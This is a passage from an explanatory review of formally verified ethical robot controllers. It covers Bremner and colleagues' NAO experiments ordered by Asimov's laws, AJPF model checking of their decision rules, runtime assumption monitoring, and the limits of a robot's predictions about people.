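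Bremner and colleagues recognise that the robot's ethics depend on its thresholds as well as its rules, and they argue that clear labels make it clear what each number does. These numbers are easier to discuss than the constants of the 2017 formula, because someone who knows nothing about programming can have an opinion on whether the robot should keep a person 1 m or 1.5 m from a hot stove, but probably not on the slope of an S-shaped curve.

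The thresholds are also meant to keep small changes in the sensor readings from having a large effect, but they do so only when both actions clear the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 m, and one rescue would leave the person 1.40 m from the danger and another 1.41 m. The robot chooses the second, even if that means ignoring an order and standing right beside the danger. An error of 2 cm could reverse the choice a second later. The 2017 layer had a margin of 0.2 to discourage needless switching, but the new comparison does not factor in what the robot is already doing.

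### Writing the rules in Python

The decision module is a BDI agent, which chooses by applying explicit rules to its beliefs. Few roboticists know the specialised languages for such agents, and connecting one to a robot's existing software can introduce new mistakes. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote BDIPython, a library that adds beliefs, goals and rules to Python, which many roboticists already use. The library also let them translate the robot's rules automatically for the model checker, whereas Dennis and colleagues had rebuilt the 2014 engine by hand.

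Each rule has a condition, called the guard, and a body, both written as Python functions. If several guards are true, the agent runs whichever of those rules comes first on its list. When all the proposed actions are too dangerous for the person, the agent acquires the belief that it needs new plans, and a rule with that belief in its guard calls the planner.

Two more rules choose the action, one for when the person is close to danger and one for when she is not. Their guards require one action to beat every other in the ordered comparison. If none does, neither rule applies and the agent selects nothing. This would happen if two leading actions tied on every criterion, so the walking and waiting times also serve as tie-breakers.

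The agent would also choose no action if the comparisons went round in a circle, which limits how engineers can make the robot less sensitive to noise. For example, they could have it ignore any difference of less than 10 cm in the person's distance from danger. Suppose three rescues leave her 1.00 m, 1.08 m and 1.16 m away, and the robot is safest in the first and least safe in the third. The first rescue beats the second because the distances count as equal and the robot is safer. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first, because 16 cm is too large to ignore. No rescue beats both of the others, so the agent would choose none of them.

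Capping the distances at a threshold avoids such circles. Each action then has a fixed list of numbers, and the module orders the lists like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs.

### Five experiments

The team again tested the layer with two NAOs. *Verifiable autonomy* (Bremner, 2019) dates the data to December 2017. The arena was the same size as before, and objects A and B stood on the side opposite the robots. In every experiment, A was dangerous and B was safe. Four cameras tracked the robots and the objects 30 times a second.

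The ethical robot walked at about 4 cm per second, roughly twice as fast as the proxy human, which walked at about 2 cm per second. Both were slower than in 2017, when the ethical robot was nearly three times as fast as the proxy human. Orders were also simpler, because the experiment's script set them and the robots did not have to speak or listen.

In the first four experiments, a robot was in danger if it came within 1 m of A. The team set the danger thresholds at 1.5 m for both robots, which left half a metre for errors in the simulation. The ethical robot counted as having reached an ordered destination when it was within 0.5 m of it, the distance at which its collision routine stopped it. The team switched off laws 4a and 4b until the fifth experiment.

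| Experiment | What it tests | Proxy human | Robot's destination | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | third law | stands still | A, with no order | went to B |
| 2. Obedience | second law over third | stands still | A, by order | went to A |
| 3. Save human | first law over third | walks to A | B, with no order | intercepted the proxy human, then went to B |
| 4. Save human and obey | first law over second and third | walks to A | A, by order | intercepted the proxy human, then went to A |
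| 5. Save human with extra rules | law 4a | walks to A | B, with no order | intercepted the proxy human nearer to A, then went to B |

The second experiment is a better test of obedience than its 2017 counterpart, because this time the robot entered the danger zone, stopping half a metre from A. The fourth experiment is also more demanding, because the order sent the robot to the same place from which it had to protect the proxy human. The robot postponed the order, rescued the proxy human and then walked into the danger itself.

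In the third experiment, the layer evaluated A, B and three interception points. A, B and the third interception point would have let the proxy human come too close to the danger. The first two interception points were safe for the proxy human but not for the robot, and the layer selected the first because it kept the robot further from A.

The interception did not go as planned, and the robot ended up approaching from the side. The first point is always the earliest one that the robot can reach in time, so there is almost no time to spare. The simulator's estimates of how long the movements would take were wrong, and the target shifted along the path as the layer recalculated. The proxy human still stopped because its collision routine responded to a robot on any side, but a person with a clear path ahead might have kept walking.

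Law 4a was meant to help with this problem. In the fifth experiment, the layer chose the second interception point because the robot would have longer to wait there. A later meeting point gives a longer wait because the proxy human is slower than the robot. Moving the point 30 cm along the path adds 15 seconds to the proxy human's journey and at most 7.5 seconds to the robot's. The robot got onto the path in front of the proxy human and stopped it head-on.

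The drawback of the extra time is that the interception happens closer to the danger, which leaves less of the path for a second attempt if the first fails. Bremner and colleagues do not test whether the better first attempt makes up for this, and they report no experiment on law 4b.

In the fifth experiment, the team added the new rule and also reduced the danger zone to 0.5 m and the thresholds to 1 m, because the extra rules would not otherwise work properly in an arena of that size. As the made-up example shows, with thresholds of 1.5 m the robot's own safety can determine the choice before the module takes the waiting time into account. In that case, switching on law 4a alone would have changed nothing. The later interception therefore resulted from the rule and the smaller thresholds together.

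The team describe one trial of each experiment and call it representative of several with the same settings. They do not say how many trials they ran or whether any failed, so the success rate is unknown. The experiments show that the whole layer can run on a physical robot and that its choices followed the intended order in five situations. The interception from the side also shows that frequent replanning can correct a plan based on a wrong prediction, at least with a proxy human that stops so readily.

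### Where the design stops

The planner depends on a rule of thumb that suits this scene, in which a person walks in a straight line and stops when a robot comes near. Bremner and colleagues say the rule "does not generalize well" and is unlikely to find the best plan even here. If someone were about to touch a hot pan, for instance, three points on the floor might not help, and the robot might do better to call out or turn off the stove. A designer would have to anticipate each kind of danger and write a rule of thumb for it.

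For later work, the team suggests a machine-learning method that would simulate a few plans and use the results to decide which to try next. This method would need an overall score for each plan, which is the kind of number the team had just removed. The score would matter less in the planner than in the decision module, which would still make the final choice by the ordered rules. A badly designed score could make the robot miss a good plan, but could not make the robot prefer a worse plan to a better one it had already found.

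The team acknowledge that the rules, like Asimov's laws, do not specify whom to save when the robot can reach only one of two people. None of the five experiments includes a second person, and the decision module has only one measurement for human safety. To add a second person, a designer would have to decide how to combine the two people's distances from danger. If the module used only the distance of the person who ended up closest to danger, it would rate saving one person no higher than saving neither, and the robot might carry out an order instead.

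## What was proved about the 2019 decision module

Writing the robot's ethics as explicit rules also allowed a model checker to examine the decision module. Bremner and colleagues had learned from the hand-built engine of 2015 that it is hard to extract an accurate model from Python code closely tied to the rest of a robot's software. This time they kept the ethical rules separate and wrote a program to translate them into a model. They then used AJPF, the Liverpool model checker, to prove that the module's choice follows the order of Asimov's laws for every combination of inputs when there are two actions to choose from, and on some further assumptions when there are three.

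### From Python rules to a model

The method checks the decision-maker alone and lets everything around it vary. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed it in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (2014) because the usual models of systems that mix continuous movement with discrete decisions scale poorly as the decisions grow more complex.

To apply it, the team needed a Java version of the BDIPython reasoning cycle, a translator for the rules, and a verification environment to stand in for the rest of the robot. The reasoning cycle and translator work for any BDIPython program that keeps to certain restrictions. Someone who writes new rules only has to list the sensor inputs and calculations that the rules use.

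Beliefs are easy to translate. BDIPython stores them in a Python dictionary, a table of names and values. Bremner and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that an entry pairing "danger_close" with 1 becomes the fact that danger is close, and an entry pairing "task" with a list of three labels becomes three facts, one for each available action.

Rules are harder, because a Python function can do almost anything and Python lacks the formal definition of its own behaviour that most BDI languages have. The team therefore restricted what a rule may contain:

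- The body is a plain sequence of commands, with no loops or if-statements. A command either adds or removes a belief, or the model treats it as an action in the outside world and ignores its inner workings.
- The guard may test beliefs and goals, combine the tests with "and", "or" and "not", and call a comparison function.
- A comparison function is a chain of if-statements, each testing a combination of yes-or-no calculations.

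The ordered comparison fits this pattern. Its second step, for instance, applies when neither action is better for the human and the first brings the robot closer to its ordered destination. The translator splits this condition into three small calculations: whether the first action is better for the human, whether the second is, and whether the first is better for obedience.

The model takes the results of these calculations from the verification environment instead of computing them, and AJPF makes the environment return every possible result in turn. On each of the three laws, either action may be better, or they may tie. On walking distance and waiting time, either may be better, but they never tie. The environment also varies whether the human is close to danger, which determines whether walking distance or waiting time applies.

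The actions in this environment are only labels, and the environment does not model an arena, objects or distances. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (2021), Dennis describes alternatives her group had tried in a proof about an autonomous aircraft. One version left the plans anonymous and varied which ethical concerns they violated. Another used named plans with fixed consequences and varied which were available, and AJPF checked that the aircraft landed on a road only when no field was available. Anonymous actions give the more general result, but they cannot reveal problems caused by the layout of a particular place.

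### Three properties for three laws

The team checked the module for the case in which a human has given the robot an order. For two actions, the properties they describe amount to this, where "better" means better once the thresholds have been applied:

1. First law: if the module has chosen an action, the other action is not better for the human.
2. Second law: if the other action would bring the robot closer to its ordered destination, the chosen one is better for the human.
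3. Third law: if the other action would be safer for the robot, the chosen one is better for the human or brings the robot closer to its ordered destination.

All three results follow from how the module chooses. It picks one action over another only if that action does better on the first consideration where they differ. If it picks the action that is less safe for the robot, a consideration that comes before the robot's safety must have favoured that action. AJPF confirmed that the rules taken from the robot's code behave this way.

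The formulas printed in the accepted manuscript do not all match these explanations. The text defines a ≺ b to mean that action a is preferable to action b, while the formal definition makes b preferable to a. The second-law formula is correct only under the text's definition, and the first-law formula only under the formal one. Under the text's definition, the first-law formula would mean that the chosen action is never better for the human than the alternative. That is false every time the robot makes a rescue, so AJPF would have rejected the formula.

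In the third-law formula, the symbols for the human's danger and the robot's danger are swapped. If ≺ means "preferable", the formula covers only cases where the rejected action was better for the human. There are no such cases, so the formula is true but doesn't show whether the robot protects itself. All three formulas also refer to a belief called "current_plan", but the robot's rules add one called "current_task".

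These are most likely typing errors, but they are worth checking because a model checker reports a formula as true even if it holds for a trivial reason. If AJPF had looked for a belief that the program never forms, it would have passed all three properties whatever the module did. The question could be settled from the verification files that Bremner and colleagues deposited with the University of Liverpool.

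### Under a minute for two actions, three days for three

The team ran the checks on an ordinary desktop computer, an iMac with four cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Property | Two actions, any inputs | Three actions, any inputs | Three actions, consistent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 s | abandoned after a week | 64 h 10 min |
| Second law | 48 s | abandoned after a week | 72 h 33 min |
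| Third law | 52 s | abandoned after a week | 76 h 19 min |
| Some action is always chosen | not reported | false | about 3 days |
| States in the model | 1,192 | not reported | 1,708,076 |

The jump comes from the number of possible inputs. For one pair of actions, each of the three laws has three possible results and the tie-breaker has two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Two actions form one pair, but three actions form three pairs, which gives 54³ = 157,464 combinations. Five actions form ten pairs, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁷. Each of these totals doubles because the human may or may not be close to danger.

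Much of this work is avoidable in principle. The robot's code stops comparing two actions at the first difference, so each pair has only eight distinct paths to a result. If the model generated each result only when it was needed, there would be 8³ = 512 cases for three actions, or 1,024 with the human's situation included. The number of states grew about 1,400-fold between the two-action and three-action checks, which suggests that AJPF checked much closer to the full set.

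Bremner and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to their choice of tool, AJPF. AJPF is slow because it can run a program's actual code, but they used it to run a Java model of the Python rules, so verification was slow even though it didn't check the Python code itself.

### Why the comparisons had to be consistent

The fourth property in the table is that the module eventually chooses one of the available actions. When the environment could return any answers at all, AJPF quickly found a counterexample.

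The cause was circular comparisons, which leave the module without a winner. Real distances, capped at the thresholds, can never produce such a circle, but the environment's answers did not have to be based on distances.

The three law properties do not rule out this failure. Each begins with "if the module has chosen an action", so a module that never chose anything would satisfy all three. The fourth property is needed to exclude such a module.

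The team then built a constrained environment, which supplies only answers that meet two assumptions. The first is that each separate comparison is transitive, meaning that if one action beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. The second is that the overall ordered comparison is also transitive and that no two actions beat each other. Just under a quarter of the combinations (38,592 of 157,464) meet both assumptions. If running time is roughly proportional to the number of combinations, the checks that the team abandoned after seven days would have needed at least eleven.

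All four properties held under these assumptions. The fourth is a modest result, because simple logic guarantees a best action if the overall comparison contains no circles and no ties. AJPF verified only that the translated rule finds that action.

The result then depends on the assumptions, and there are good reasons to accept them. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the overall comparison is consistent if the underlying distances and times behave as distances and times do. They also assume that no two actions have exactly the same value on any measurement, and leave removing that condition to future work. Exact ties are unlikely between measured distances but easier to imagine between waiting times, because two errands that involve no interception might both have a wait of zero.

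### Whether three actions are enough

When the human is in danger, the planner adds three actions to the controller's two, so the robot compares five. Bremner and colleagues say that checking three is sufficient because the planner adds three, but that count omits the controller's two.

The conclusion can still be defended by a different argument. The module chooses an action only if it beats each of the others separately. A violation of one of the three laws would therefore involve only the chosen action and one other, and the check with two actions already covers every such pair.

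The guarantee that the module chooses an action also holds for five actions. We can compare the actions one at a time and keep the winner each time. The final winner has beaten every action considered after it took the lead. If an earlier action could beat it, some three actions would form a circle, each beating the next, and the consistent environment rules that out. So if every group of three has a best action and no two actions tie, the whole set also has a best action.

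This argument is about the rule on paper, so it would not rule out a programming mistake that appeared only with longer lists, such as a loop that skipped the fifth action. Such a mistake is unlikely in a few lines of code, and testing the code on random lists of five actions would take little effort.

### What stands behind each link

A rescue depends on several things going right in sequence, and AJPF examined only some of them.

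| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The choice follows the order of the laws, given the comparison results | AJPF, for two and three actions |
| The module chooses some action | AJPF, if comparisons are consistent and never tie |
| The comparisons are consistent | informal proof by hand |
| The Java model behaves like the Python program | the design of the translator |
| The code compares distances with thresholds correctly | the experiments |
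| The simulator's predictions are accurate enough | the experiments |
| The tracking system locates everyone correctly | the experiments |
| The person stops | the experiments, with a robot programmed to stop |

The row on thresholds covers the function that decides which of two actions is better for the human, which is one of the calculations that the model replaced with arbitrary answers. If someone had typed "less than" instead of "greater than" in that function, the robot would have preferred actions that put people in danger, and AJPF would still have proved exactly the same properties.

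Bremner and colleagues also did not prove that the Java model matches the Python library that runs on the robot. The model repeats the reasoning cycle as they understood it. For full assurance, they recommend a model checker that works directly on Python, or a version of AJPF for Jython, which runs Python programs on the Java virtual machine.

The verified version of the module had an order in force and both tie-breaking rules switched on, a combination that none of the five experiments used. The two experiments with an order had the tie-breakers switched off, and the one with a tie-breaker had no order. This hardly matters for the three laws, because dropping a consideration leaves the rest in the same sequence. But the guarantee that the module chooses an action does not carry over, because without tie-breakers it would be unable to choose between two actions that are good enough on every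 count.

None of the four properties covers the rule that calls the planner, so only the experiments support the robot's ability to propose a rescue, the main advance over earlier governors. Because each property concerns a single decision, a robot could also satisfy all four while switching back and forth between two rescues, as long as each choice was the best one according to the predictions at that moment.

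Bremner and colleagues believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, though they add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. Their abstract is more accurate, because it claims verification only for the robot's ethical reasoning. The achievement is still substantial, because the rules that AJPF checked came from the robot's own code. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes related work by Dennis and others as showing that an agent selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy. The 2019 robot likewise can choose only among the actions it has simulated, and it ranks them by the order its designers wrote.

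### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A proof that depends on assumptions about the world stops applying when those assumptions fail. Bremner and colleagues suggest having the robot monitor for such failures, using a method from *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018).

An engineer describes the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula for the sequences of events that may occur. Software turns this formula into both the environment that AJPF uses during verification and a monitor that runs on the finished system. If an event occurs that the formula does not allow, the monitor reports that the system has left the conditions under which the proof holds. Ferrando and colleagues write that nobody can then guarantee that the system is well-behaved. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) proposes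 that the system should then reason again about whether it is safe.

Using a single formula for the environment and the monitor ensures that both rely on the same assumption. If different people wrote them separately, the monitor might check for the wrong one.

The method had not been applied to the ethical robot. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) deposited two cruise-control programs with the work as its examples. For the NAO, a monitor would read the comparison results in every cycle and raise an alarm if they formed a circle or if two actions tied. Circles should never occur if the distances are coded correctly, so an alarm for a circle would point to a bug. The monitor would be most useful for ties, which can occur, because the robot could then fall back on a fixed choice such as the first action on the list.

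A monitor of this kind would not detect that the simulator had wrongly predicted where a person was going, because it checks only the proof's assumptions, and the simulator's accuracy is not one of them. To catch such errors, engineers would have to state what they expect of people, for example that anyone walking keeps roughly to a straight line, and have the monitor check that too. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) goes some way towards this. It describes a monitor that checks each assumption in a list about a robot's surroundings against the latest observations, so it can report which one has failed.

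### Priorities that change with the situation

The 2019 robot applies the same order of priorities everywhere. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a program, Juno, whose priorities can vary with the context. Juno controls an imaginary smart home and can turn on the lights or a games console, or evacuate the residents.

Juno starts each cycle with a default list of values and adjusts it for every context that currently applies. Each context has a condition and a set of changes to make when that condition holds. For instance, being able to see has value by default, but none at night when everyone is asleep. Two contexts that can apply at once must not assign different values to the same thing, so the order in which Juno applies them doesn't matter.

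An ethical reasoner, of which the team tried two versions, then decides which actions are permissible. The utilitarian version adds up the values of each action's consequences and picks the action with the highest total. The Kantian version forbids using a person merely as a means to someone else's end. When noisy children disturb a parent who is watching television, the utilitarian version has the house turn on the games console to quieten them. The Kantian version forbids this, because the children would be serving the parent's purpose and gain nothing from it. If the parent is wrapping the children's Christmas presents, it allows the console, since the children benefit from the presents. The Kantian rule can only forbid actions, so the team used the utilitarian calculation to choose among those that remained.

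AJPF explored every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them. It proved, for both versions, that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. As with the NAO, the proof covers only what the agent believes and attempts, so it would still hold if a broken smoke alarm kept the agent from learning of a fire or a locked door made the evacuation fail.

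This is a different kind of property from those checked in 2019. In her 2021 slides, Dennis says that once the people affected have approved a system's values, one thing left to prove is that the program chooses the best option according to those values. Bremner and colleagues checked this. She also recommends "sanity checks", such as an overriding safety rule, because values that look reasonable can have bad results when combined.

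Her example is a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. It assigns 10 to people being safe, −1 to having the lights on, −1 to people leaving the house, and either 2 or 0 to being able to see, depending on the context. An action is allowed only if its consequences add up to more than zero. The failure can be reconstructed from these values. In a fire on a dark night, people cannot get out unless they can see, so an attempt to evacuate achieves nothing and scores 0. Turning on the lights first would help, but if seeing is worth 0, that action scores −1, so neither action is allowed. Every value was defensible and the program applied them correctly, so only a check of the outcome would find the fault.

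### Governors after 2021

Rafael Cardoso and others developed a more general design in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). Several reasoners each assess a situation from one point of view, an arbiter weighs their advice, and an execution agent carries out the decision. In Dennis's diagram, the reasoners cover safety, privacy, dignity and politeness. The paper demonstrates the design in two case studies, one utilitarian and one based on duties and permissions. Its abstract does not mention a proof. A proof would have to deal mainly with the arbiter, because that is where one value takes priority over another.

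The 2025 paper *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* models risk-based ethical decisions with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. The mathematics of Petri nets is well understood, so the decision models can be formally checked. These checks again apply to a model of the decision, with the risks as inputs.

In 2026, researchers have paid more attention to rules with exceptions, which they call SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. The paper treats each exception as replacing the instruction before it,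 because earlier attempts to treat "unless" as a form of "or" led to logical inconsistencies.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to check a robot's design against such rules. Engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a notation for robot software that can represent the passage of time, and a model checker either verifies that the design follows the rules or returns a sequence of events that breaks one. In the paper's example, the designers of a care robot had accidentally made it finish its current task before responding to an emergency, and the model checker found the violation.

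Another difference is that Bremner and colleagues extracted a model from the robot's code, whereas RoboChart's tools can generate code from the verified model. Engineers then don't have to write the program twice, but they still have to trust that the tools translate the model correctly.

Other systems check decisions as they arise. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes one for a robot arm. A neural network estimates the risk of an action, and explicit rules about obligations can override the controller. The network can respond to situations that nobody has described in advance, but the rules depend on its estimate, much as the NAO's rules depended on its simulator. A proof about the rules would not show how often the network is wrong.

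*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also enforces SLEEC rules while an assistive care robot is running. Its evaluation considered whether the rules were the right ones, which model checking cannot establish. The researchers asked academic experts in formal verification, software engineering and the ethics of autonomous systems whether each rule was understandable, correct and in line with the ethical concerns of the scenario, and whether any rules were missing. One expert proposed replacing part of the first rule with two complementary ones that would better respect the user's autonomy. People who receive or give care might well have found different gaps.

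## How far the robot's predictions can be trusted

Both proofs would still hold for a robot whose simulator was always wrong, because the model checker supplied the predictions. Whether a robot helps anyone in practice depends on how accurate its simulator is, and mostly on how well it represents the person. The robot can simulate itself by running a copy of its own control program, but it has no copy of whatever controls the person's behavior.

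### What the robot assumes about people

The 2014 engine used the simplest possible model of a person. Winfield and colleagues had it assume that the proxy human would carry on in a straight line at its current speed. Bremner and colleagues list four assumptions for the 2019 robot, and people can break all of them:

| What the robot assumes | What a person might do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
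| She walks straight to her goal | go round a puddle, or slow down to read a message | the robot waits at a point she never passes, or mistimes its arrival |
| Her goal is one of the objects the robot has on record | wander about, or walk over to a friend | the robot assigns her the object nearest her line of travel, which may be the wrong one |
| She does not know which objects are dangerous | reach for a hot pan with an oven glove on | the robot obstructs someone who is in no need of help |
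| She stops when the robot comes within half a metre | step round it, or trip over it | the rescue fails, or the robot causes the injury |

In the arena, these assumptions were close to true because the team had also programmed the proxy human. The trials therefore show how the robot behaves when its model of the other agent is nearly right.

Vanderelst and Winfield call a general and reliable model of human behaviour "a daunting challenge", but they think models for particular situations might be enough. In a factory hall, for example, a robot could infer a worker's goal from a short list of jobs. This approach seems plausible for predicting where people walk but less convincing for inferring what they know, since a visitor who is unaware of the danger can take the same path to an open fuse box as an electrician who understands it.

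A robot could ask whether the person knows about the danger. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home-support robot whose owner smokes might check that the owner knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke without interfering. This works for a danger that develops over years, but there is no time to ask someone who is two seconds from a hole.

Dennis and Fisher also point out that simulating movement reveals little about some kinds of harm, such as the loss of privacy within a family or of a person's freedom to make her own decisions. Even a perfect prediction of where everyone will walk would not help a robot prevent these harms.

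### What a wrong prediction costs

Winfield gives three reasons why an internal simulation can misjudge an action. Sensor errors may put an object in the wrong place at the start, the simulator may be too crude, or the simulation may end before the danger appears. He regards the sensor problem as common to all robots and animals, and the other two as matters of careful design.

A more detailed simulator takes more computing time. Stage, the e-puck's simulator, ran at 600 times real time. Winfield cites a simulation of a humanoid with a complex, human-like body that ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that speed, looking 10 seconds ahead would take 40 seconds for each candidate action. He suggests a simulator that adjusts its level of detail to the hazard, but says developing one would be a substantial research problem.

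If an engine only vetoes actions, a false alarm may just make the robot overcautious, but it sends a robot that carries out rescues into the path of someone who was never in danger.

The danger scores from 2014, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, show how sure the robot should be that a person will fall before it steps in. Suppose stepping in would certainly prevent the fall but cause a collision, and the person would fall with probability *p* if the robot stayed away. The expected danger scores are then 4 for stepping in and 10*p* for staying away, so stepping in is better only if *p* is above 0.4.

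The engine cannot make this comparison because it simulates each action once, which in effect sets *p* to 0 or 1. It could estimate *p* by repeating each simulation with slightly different headings for the person. But the e-puck can run only 30 simulations per cycle, so with ten repetitions per action it could test only three actions.

### When a new simulation comes too late

Both robots kept their errors small by starting each cycle from the person's latest measured position. This worked because the prediction error shrinks in proportion to the distance the robot can still drive. If a person moves at speed *u* and the robot has her heading wrong by an angle θ, its prediction for *T* seconds ahead is off by about *uT* sin θ. In those *T* seconds, a robot with speed *v* can drive a distance *vT*. With the e-puck speeds and a heading error of 5 degrees, the correction takes at most about 6%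 of that distance.

A sudden turn is harder to correct. In the second trial of 2014, the robot intercepted the proxy human 1.6 seconds after the engine predicted the fall. The engine can also take up to a second to account for a new danger, so the total delay could reach 2.6 seconds. The proxy human covered 18 cm in that time, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.6 m. A person who turned towards the hole from less than 3.6 m away would fall in if the robot took the full 2.6 seconds to reach her.

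Wrong guesses about a person's goal also appear and disappear suddenly. If she is walking towards the gap between a dangerous object and a safe one, a one-degree change in her heading can switch the 2019 robot's guess from one object to the other, and its prediction from harm to safety or back. Repeating the prediction helps only once she is clearly heading for one side, and by then she may be close to the dangerous object.

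Timing errors also persisted in 2019, when the robot met the proxy human from the side instead of head-on.

Because the engine discards its old predictions, it also can't check them against what people actually did. If a person has been somewhere other than predicted for the last five cycles, the sixth prediction deserves less trust. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* cites work by Millard and colleagues, who compared the real and simulated behaviour of robots in a swarm to detect faults. An ethical robot could make the same comparison for people, alongside the run-time checks that Bremner and colleagues suggested for the assumptions behind their proof. It could then keep its distance from anyone whose movements it had been predicting badly.

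### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues measured how much the predictions help a robot that has only itself to protect. They built a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide, with no hole in the floor, and gave one e-puck a consequence engine and the task of driving 2 m from one end to the other. Five more e-pucks started at random positions and headings and drove around at 6 to 8 cm per second, turning away from walls and each other.

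The engine had to simulate the other robots turning away from walls and from one another, as well as moving in straight lines. It could therefore predict, for example, that two of them would meet and one would then turn into the ethical robot's path.

The measure of danger was the share of the run during which another robot was within 22 cm. Blum and colleagues compared the engine with a reactive robot, which drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Both controllers faced the same starting layouts, 54 with real robots and 88 in pure simulation. These are the averages:

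| | Real, reactive | Real, with engine | Simulated, reactive | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

The engine cut the danger by more than 90%, but the real robot took 61% longer and drove 37% further. The paper's text gives these increases as about 50% and 30%, which are close to the averages of the real and simulated results. Time rose more than distance because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass.

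In a post for Robohub, also called *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Winfield writes that the engine reduced the danger to a mean of zero. That is nearly true of the simulated runs, but the remaining danger was about six times as high with real robots. Blum and colleagues attribute this to the reality gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in the world. The simulated runs had no such gap because the same simulator produced both the predictions and the events.

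They also measured the prediction error directly, by letting six robots drive around for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with the simulator's predictions. The error was larger for longer predictions, and its main cause was probably a calibration mistake. The tracking system's coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees relative to the arena. This shifted the simulated walls by about 6 cm at the ends of the corridor, 1.1 m from the centre, and a better model of the robots' motors would not have corrected it.

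The experiment is good evidence that the engine worked in a busy space, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from simulating. The robot with the engine received every robot's position from the motion-capture system, while the reactive robot could sense only a few centimetres, so some of the improvement must have come from seeing further. A fairer comparison would have given the reactive robot the same tracking data and a simple rule, such as slowing down whenever another robot came within 40 cm.

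The danger measure also counts close approaches, not injuries, and even the reactive robot avoided collisions. Blum and colleagues chose a demanding distance, since preliminary tests suggested that the robot could barely stay 20 cm away from the others in such a crowded corridor.

The engine's biggest advantage was that it ran the same program that controlled the other robots. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between such a model and what a robot could learn for itself is particularly large for people in a museum. They point to research in which simple rules reproduce how pedestrians move on a pavement or how crowds flee in a panic. Such rules may describe a crowd well but still fail to predict what an individual does, such as turning round because she has forgotten her umbrella.

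The experiment also showed that a robot can look too far ahead. If it simulates far enough, every action eventually leads to danger and the robot stands still. Blum and colleagues let the look-ahead vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When the engine predicted danger for an action, it shortened that action's look-ahead by a fifth and immediately simulated the action again. When the action was safe, it lengthened the look-ahead by half for the next cycle.

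Under this rule, a robot ignores a danger 9 seconds away when its look-ahead drops from 10 seconds to 8. That is reasonable for a robot protecting itself, because it can swerve later, but a robot trying to save a person from a fall may need those 9 seconds to reach them.

### Computing everywhere a person could go

A consequence engine simulates one likely future for each action. Reachability analysis instead computes every position that a person could reach within a given time, and the robot avoids them all. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed this approach for robot arms that work near people. In *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* (2018), Aaron Pereira and Althoff compute a region meant to contain every position that a person's arm could reach in the next moments. They deliberately make the region too large,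 so that errors keep the robot too far from the person rather than let it come too close.

The robot moves in short steps. Before each step, it checks that it could complete the step and then brake to a standstill before the person could reach it. If so, it takes the step; otherwise, it carries out the stop it checked last time. Every step therefore begins with a stop already known to be safe, so the guarantee holds however long the robot runs.

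Suppose a robot and a person are about to pass each other in a corridor, and the person may turn. The robot drives at up to 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and plans in steps of 0.1 seconds. It assumes that she moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in ISO 13855, an international standard for positioning safety equipment around machines. At speed *v* the robot needs *v*/2 seconds to brake. For a guarantee that covers her walking straight at it, the gap between them must be larger than

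1.6 × (0.1 + *v*/2) + 0.1*v* + *v*²/4

The first term is the distance she can walk before the robot stops. The others are the distances the robot travels during the step and while braking. At 1 m/s, the total is 1.31 m.

| Gap as they pass | Speed if the robot simulates her walking straight on | Highest speed that the reachability check allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 1 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
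| 0.4 m | 1 m/s | just under 0.25 m/s |

The simulating robot does not slow down, because it predicts only one future, in which she walks past. If she turns towards it when the gap is 0.4 m, she can reach it in 0.25 seconds. After one planning step, the robot has 0.15 seconds left to brake, so it is still moving at 0.7 m/s when they collide. At the speeds in the last column, the robot would have stopped before she touched it, whichever way she turned.

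The drawback is that the robot slows down for everyone, including the great majority who walk straight past. If the gap is less than 16 cm, it has to wait until the person has gone by. A consequence engine with a wider safety distance would also have slowed down or kept further away, but that distance would be based on a guess about how wrong the prediction might be.

The guarantee from reachability analysis fails if a person moves faster or the brakes are weaker than the calculation assumes, or if the sensors miss the person altogether. Engineers can measure these limits or set them generously, and the robot does not have to guess what the person intends. The guarantee does not rule out all contact, because a person can still walk into a robot that has stopped.

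### Why preventing a fall is harder

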